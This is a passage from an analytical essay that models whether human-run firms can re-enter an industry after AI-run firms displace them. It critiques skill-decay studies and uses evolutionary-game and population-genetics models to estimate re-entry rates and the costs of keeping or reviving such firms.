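The paper also tests a rule requiring people to do some tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, capability ends at 0.159 without the rule and at 0.305 when people must do 20% of tasks without AI. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct but easy to misread, since people still lose more than 60% of the skill they started with. Requiring 30% of tasks still leaves capability below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, while requiring 40% raises it to 0.528. Unreliable AI has a similar effect because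 people have to practise when it fails. If it fails in a quarter of the periods, capability ends at 0.346 instead of 0.127.

### How well the data support it

The forgetting rates look empirical, but the paper derives each one from a single observed decline:

rate = −ln(1 − decline) / time

For colonoscopy, a 21% decline over 12 weeks gives a rate of 0.02 a week. Any decline would have given some rate, so the fit doesn't test the model. But the model predicts that if the decline continued at that rate, doctors who found adenomas in 28% of patients would find them in only 10% after a year, and nobody has shown a decline close to that size.

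Some of the other inputs are weaker. For pilots, the paper treats a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill over a 20-year career. For navigation, it converts a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory into a decline of about 30%. The rates range from 0.002 a month for pilots to 0.047 a session for students, so a modeller could use them to justify almost any speed of skill loss.

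The paper's main test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model explains 94.6% of the variation with three parameters, but that count appears to leave out the starting score that the equation also requires for each country. Countries that did well in 2003 mostly still did well later, so predicting that every country would repeat its first score would probably fit quite well too.

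Many other things changed as internet use rose. The average score in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points in this period, and 17 of those points were lost after 2018, a period that included the pandemic school closures. The paper acknowledges that its analysis can't establish a cause, and that the evidence supports its decay rates but not its threshold or its claim that recovery is harder than loss, the two parts that matter most for re-entry.

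*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a related model with even less data behind it. Sahoo argues that public institutions lose the ability to recover once human expertise falls below a critical level. In the simulations, this loss takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions. These figures follow from assumed equations and shouldn't go into a model of firms. But the model usefully includes competition for funding, since rebuilding expertise has to compete for money with crises and with AI systems that already work. The re-entry cost could therefore be prohibitive even if the skill itself were easy to relearn.

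### Knowing a trade and running a firm

All of these cases concern a technique, whereas a human-run firm is defined by who makes the decisions. An AI-run watch company might employ hundreds of watchmakers and so preserve every manual skill, even if no human there has set a price or chosen a supplier for 30 years. The founder of a new human-run firm would then need managers rather than craftsmen.

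Management skills may be easier to replace, because they are less specific to one industry. If only the bakeries have become AI-run, a founder can hire someone who has managed a restaurant. But this depends on other industries staying human-run. Barrow could call on Electric Boat because the Americans had kept building submarines. If AI takes over management in most industries at about the same time, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns it might, there will be no human-run industry nearby to learn from, and estimates based on the historical costs will be too low.

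AI could also bring re-entry costs lower than they have ever been. Poor records hampered the Fogbank engineers, but an AI-run firm can keep a complete log of its decisions and explain them to anyone it is allowed to talk to. The hints that protected the students' learning suggest that AI can teach people as well as replace them. But the logs would belong to the AI-run firms, which have no obvious reason to train a competitor. The logs would also describe methods suited to machines, such as changing prices every few seconds, which would be little help to a person who wants to set prices once a week.

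### Three sets of assumptions

The evidence is too limited for a single estimate, but it can support a low, a middle and a high case for the 20-firm industry. Suppose a founder's net cost just after the extinction is 6.9 million, which gives the usual μ of 0.001 when founders' β is 1 per million. This includes 1 million for learning to run the firm. The learning cost doubles in the middle case, where a tenth of the old experience survives, and quadruples in the high case, where none does. Each column holds its cost constant for 30 years. If rebuilding takes five years, a return can begin in only 25 of those years.

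| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience lost per month | None, as Thompson thinks possible | 4%, as in aircraft production | 15% to 25%, the first Liberty ship estimates |
| What survives | People, tools and records, as at Zenith | Some staff and outside help, as at Barrow | Few records and almost no experts, as with Fogbank |
| Cost of learning to run the firm | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
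| Time needed to rebuild | None | 5 years, close to the Astute delay | 8 years, as with Fogbank |
| Re-entry rate μ | 0.001 | 0.00037 | 0.00005 |
| No return within 30 years, human-run firms 10% fitter | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| No return within 30 years, AI-run firms 10% fitter | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |

These percentages assume 80 replacements a year. They also depend heavily on the initial cost of learning to run the firm, set here at 1 million, an invented figure with no counterpart in the historical cases. If that cost is 3 million and the total is still 6.9 million, μ falls to 0.00005 in the middle case and to about one in eight million in the high case. Finding out what it costs to train a manager in the actual industry would therefore narrow the range more than another estimate of how fast shipyards lose know-how.

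## Preserving or reintroducing human-run firms

A government or foundation that doesn't want to wait for founders can keep one human-run firm open permanently, so that the type never dies out, or pay for several to open together after human-run firms have died out.

### One firm that never closes

Suppose 19 of the 20 firms are AI-run, r is 1.1, and nothing can replace the last human-run firm. The chance that the human-run firm is copied next is 1/(1 + 19 × 1.1), or about 4.6%, which is 46 times the re-entry rate of 0.001. If r is 1.5, the chance is 3.4%.

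Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, analysed Moran processes with permanent members of this kind. A zealot never changes its strategy, but others can copy it. With one human-run zealot, the all-AI state can't occur. If it is also true that nobody founds AI-run firms in an all-human industry, the all-human state is the only absorbing one, and human-run firms are certain to take over, however large r is.

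When r is 1.1, protection raises the last human-run firm's chance of taking over from 1.75% to 100%, but this isn't good news, because the increase results only from the model's assumption that this firm can't fail.

The time until takeover is more informative. Let i be the number of ordinary firms that are human-run, out of N, and let M be the number of permanent ones. For human-run firms, the ratio of loss to gain at the next replacement is r × i/(i + M). If q(k) is the product of these ratios from i = 1 to k, with q(0) = 1, Nakajima and Masuda's formula for the average time, starting with no ordinary human-run firms, is

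the sum, for j from 0 to N − 1, of q(j) × [1/(gain(0) × q(0)) + … + 1/(gain(j) × q(j))]

For 19 ordinary firms and one permanent one, this gives:

| Fitter type | Return time with μ at 0.001 and no permanent firm | Time to all-human with one permanent firm | Years at 80 replacements a year | Years at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run, by 50% | 6.6 million | 26,100 | 326 | 13,000 |
| AI-run, by 10% | 57,000 | 1,009 | 13 | 505 |
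| Neither | 20,000 | 606 | 8 | 303 |
| Human-run, by 10% | 9,400 | 423 | 5 | 212 |
| Human-run, by 50% | 3,000 | 219 | 3 | 109 |

The permanent firm helps more than a 46-fold rise in the re-entry rate would. By the exact return-time formula, a μ of 0.046 would give about 4,600 replacements in the second row, compared with 1,009 with the permanent firm. This is because founders can keep copying the permanent firm while its first copies struggle.

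The eventual takeover by human-run firms, though certain, can be too far off to matter. With r at 1.5 and 80 replacements a year, they have about a 9% chance of taking over within 30 years. Until they do, they hold about three of the 20 places on average, and about 30% of the time the permanent firm is the only human-run one. In an industry of 100 firms with one permanent firm and r at 1.1, the takeover takes about two million replacements. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) reports the same difficulty in simulations of 100 players, where the times became too long to simulate when there were too few zealots.

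Adding a second permanent firm cuts the takeover time from 1,009 replacements to 470 when r is 1.1, and from 26,100 to about 3,900 when r is 1.5. Nakajima and Masuda also show how many zealots a large population needs for a fast takeover. Applied to firms, their condition is that M/N, the ratio of permanent to ordinary firms, must be at least r − 1. This means at least one permanent firm for every ten ordinary ones when r is 1.1, and one for every two when r is 1.5. With fewer, the takeover time grows exponentially with the size of the industry.

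The certainty also disappears once people can found AI-run firms again. Suppose that one in 1,000 replacements in an all-human industry brings in an AI-run firm. In the long run, the industry with one permanent firm is then all-human 89% of the time when r is 1.1 and 12% of the time when r is 1.5.

Assuming that protection is permanent is also a strong political assumption, because a later government can end a subsidy. If r is 1.5 and the protection ends when three of the 20 firms are human-run, the chance that human-run firms take over is less than one in a thousand. Lo and Zhao find something similar in their model of AI evolution, where restrictions can establish helpful behaviour, but the behaviour erodes after the restrictions end unless people continue to reward it.

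### Reopening several firms at once

After an extinction, the fixation formula gives the number of human-run firms that must open together:

| Fitter type | Firms needed for an even chance of takeover (of 20) | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run, by 50% | 19 | 20 |
| AI-run, by 10% | 15 | 20 |
| Neither | 10 | 18 |
| Human-run, by 10% | 6 | 16 |
| Human-run, by 50% | 2 | 6 |

If AI-run firms keep even a 10% advantage, reintroducing human-run firms means replacing 15 firms, three-quarters of the industry, for a slightly better than even chance of success. At a net cost of 6.9 million per firm, this would cost about 104 million. Waiting until human-run firms have the 10% advantage would reduce the number of replacements to six and the cost to 41 million.

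Opening human-run firms together rather than one at a time is worthwhile mainly while AI-run firms are fitter. When AI-run firms are 10% fitter, 15 human-run firms opened together have a 55% chance of taking over, compared with 23% if each is opened only after the last has failed. When human-run firms are 10% fitter, six have a 51% chance if opened together and a 49% chance if opened separately. Opening them separately takes longer, but the sponsor can stop paying after the first success.

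In a coordination game, a group of entrants also has to pass a threshold. With the payoffs used earlier, human-run firms earn more than AI-run ones only when they make up at least 15 of the 20 firms. Selection therefore favours a coordinated entry of 15 firms, which leads to a takeover 67% of the time. An entry of 13 firms has an even chance of taking over, because random changes can raise their number to 15.

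Firms that deal mainly with one another might avoid the threshold. Miękisz's *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* reviews a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which each player meets one random partner per round. If everyone then adopts the strategy that earned more on average, two newcomers who happen to meet can convert the whole population. In a population of 20, two newcomers meet with probability 1/19.

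Introducing a cluster of human-run firms works only if human-run partners earn more from each other than AI-run partners do. In the invented example they earn less, so the cluster would not convert any AI-run firms. A sponsor should therefore compare these earnings before paying for a cluster.

### Founders from other industries and countries

Founders may also arrive from places where human-run firms still exist. Population genetics treats this as migration, as in the continent–island model, where a fixed share of each generation on an island comes from a continent. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) notes that the island can't lose any type that immigrants keep bringing, and that immigration enters the equations in the same form as mutation.

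This gives a way to estimate μ. If one replacement in 50 brings in a founder from outside, and 5% of the firms outside are human-run, μ is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If a change that affects every industry at once cuts the outside share to 0.5%, μ falls to 0.0001, so migration is a poor safeguard against such a change.

Migration can also eliminate human-run firms from a country that would otherwise be a refuge for them. Suppose human-run firms are 10% fitter in that country, but every firm arriving from abroad is AI-run. Adapted to firms, the survey's condition for the local type to survive in a very large population is that newcomers make up less than 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, of each generation. Above that share, human-run firms disappear from the country despite their advantage.

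Occasional arrivals may not be enough to keep a type present. *Allelic Richness following Population Founding Events* (Greenbaum, Templeton and colleagues, 2014) simulated small animal populations that had lost a genetic variant when they were founded. Conservationists often rely on a rule that one migrant per generation preserves diversity. For a variant with a frequency of 20% in the source population, about one migrant per generation was enough to keep it present 95% of the time. For a variant with a frequency of 2%, it took between 9 and 30 migrants per generation, depending on the population's size and growth.

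In one scenario, the variant was often absent with one migrant per generation, but this did not show in its average frequency, which was almost the same as with 30. The simulations left out selection, so human-run firms facing fitter rivals would need still more arrivals.

Geography may help the last human-run firms slightly. *Fixation and extinction in time-fluctuating spatially structured metapopulations* (2025) models groups linked by migration so slow that a successful invader takes over its group before the next invader arrives. Each group can then be treated as a single unit. Applied to five towns with four bakeries each and r at 1.1, this method gives the last town with only human-run bakeries a 10.4% chance of eventually converting the other four towns. Four human-run bakeries in a single market of 20 would have an 8.1% chance of taking over the market.

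### Firms in storage

A type can also survive while inactive, for example as seeds in the soil. *A new coalescent for seed-bank models* (Blath, González Casanova and colleagues, 2014) shows how a type can vanish from the living population and return when an old seed germinates. In the model, a fixed number of seeds germinate each generation, and new seeds from the living plants replace them.

The business equivalent might be a reserve of retired managers, complete records, unused licences and mothballed premises. Zenith's hidden tools were one such reserve. An industry with a reserve but no active human-run firms is in a different state from one that has lost the trade altogether, so the modeller has to track the reserve as well as the 20 firms.

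In Blath and colleagues' model, a seed bank much larger than the living population keeps a nearly constant mixture of types and supplies these to the living plants. A much smaller seed bank soon has the same mixture as the living plants. A small reserve of managers could similarly lose what it was meant to preserve if its members regularly take jobs in AI-run firms and their replacements come from those firms.

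Dormant stocks also decay, some much faster than others. Lennon, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Principles of seed banks*, report that less than 10% of the seeds of one desert plant lasted beyond five years, while dormant zooplankton have hatched from lake sediments after more than a century. At the desert plant's rate, a reserve of 20 managers would shrink to fewer than two in five years. Written records last longer, but they help only if someone can still use them.

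Lennon and colleagues also explain when dormancy benefits a population. A dormant organism still uses energy to maintain and repair its cells. In their analysis, populations do better without dormancy if conditions are good most of the time. If conditions change slowly, it is best to become dormant when they turn bad and wake when they improve. Slow change is more plausible for an industry, which suggests storing a firm's records and tools when it closes and reviving it when customers return, instead of reopening firms at random intervals.

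### Fixed agents among people who adapt

Most research on permanent agents is about whether they can change others' behaviour. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that a small fraction of artificial agents can substantially affect human behaviour, even if they follow a fixed strategy. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* examines how many agents are needed to have such an effect.

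The model uses the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum of money and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Proposers offer either 50% or 10%, and receivers either accept anything or insist on 50%. Each role has 100 people, who imitate more successful players by the Fermi rule and occasionally switch strategies at random. Some AI agents also play. AI proposers always offer 50%, and AI receivers always refuse 10%.

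When people respond only weakly to differences in payoff, one AI receiver is enough to make both groups of people fair nearly all the time in the long run. About 58 are needed when people respond very strongly, and AI proposers alone then have no effect. Receivers have more influence because each refusal makes low offers less profitable, whereas a generous proposer gives people the same amount whether or not they would have accepted less.

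More discriminating AI proposers offer 50% only to receivers who insist on it. About eight such proposers were enough under strong selection. However, they know in advance what each receiver will accept, which real sellers rarely know. They also produced near-complete fairness in only about half of the parameter combinations tested, compared with 88% for the fixed agents. These figures are not directly comparable, because the fixed-agent tests could include up to 100 AI receivers as well as 100 AI proposers.

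In this model the AIs are fixed and the people adapt, whereas a permanent human-run firm would be fixed while the AI-run firms around it adapted. The figures of 58 and eight therefore can't be used to estimate how many firms to protect. With human-run firms as the fixed agents, more of them would probably still be needed when others follow payoffs closely, as with the rise from r = 1.1 to r = 1.5. Refusing may also still work better than setting an example. A public buyer that purchases only from human-run firms would change what rivals earn, while a subsidised firm would only give them something to copy.

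### Is it worth paying to keep a firm alive?

Supporters of preservation can point to the time it saves. A working firm can also train people, which an archive can't do.

Critics can reply that a subsidised firm may not preserve much. With few customers it gets little practice, and in the simulations described earlier, mandatory practice only partly protected skills. The firm may also adapt to its sponsor's wishes and become something no investor would copy. Nakajima and Masuda note that in a related model by Mobilia, where players don't imitate the permanent cooperators, cooperation no longer always wins. Stored organisms have a similar weakness. Lennon and colleagues point out that types from the past don't always suit later conditions.

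Preserving human-run firms also costs money every year. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* similarly notes that the upkeep of its own agents could reduce total welfare even while fairness improves. Rebuilding human-run firms costs more, but is needed only if people later want them back.

A simple calculation shows what decides between the options. Suppose that the need for human-run firms arises with the same probability each year, and that upkeep ends when it does. The expected cost per year of waiting is then

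yearly upkeep + yearly chance of need × cost of restoring the firms

With invented costs, in millions:

| Option | Yearly upkeep | Cost when needed | Expected yearly cost, 0.5% chance of need | 2% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing and rebuild | 0 | 60 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Keep records and tools | 0.1 | 45 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| Keep a working firm | 1 | 20 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

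Each option is the cheapest in one column. The archive is cheaper than keeping nothing once the chance of need exceeds 0.7% a year, and the working firm is cheaper than the archive above 3.6%. Comparing the working firm only with keeping nothing would put its break-even point at 2.5%, which is too low because the archive is still cheaper at that level.

The critics' doubts about quality greatly affect this comparison. If the working firm is useless half the time it is needed, and the sponsor must then rebuild for 60 million, the average cost when the firm is needed rises from 20 million to 40 million. Keeping the firm then beats the archive only if the chance of need is above 18% a year.

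The delay in restoring human-run firms strengthens the case for keeping one in operation. Suppose that each year without human-run firms costs customers 10 million, and that restoring them takes eight years from nothing, as with Fogbank, five from an archive and one from a working firm. A reliable working firm is then worth keeping if the chance of needing it is above 1.4% a year.

The interest rate doesn't affect these break-even points, because upkeep is paid over the same years in which the need could arise. The rate does matter if the need can't arise for a long time. Suppose there is no chance of it for 20 years and a 5% chance each year after that, with interest at 3% and no cost of delay. In today's money, a reliable working firm would cost about 22 million in upkeep to save an expected 14 million on rebuilding. The archive would cost 2.2 million and save 5.1 million.
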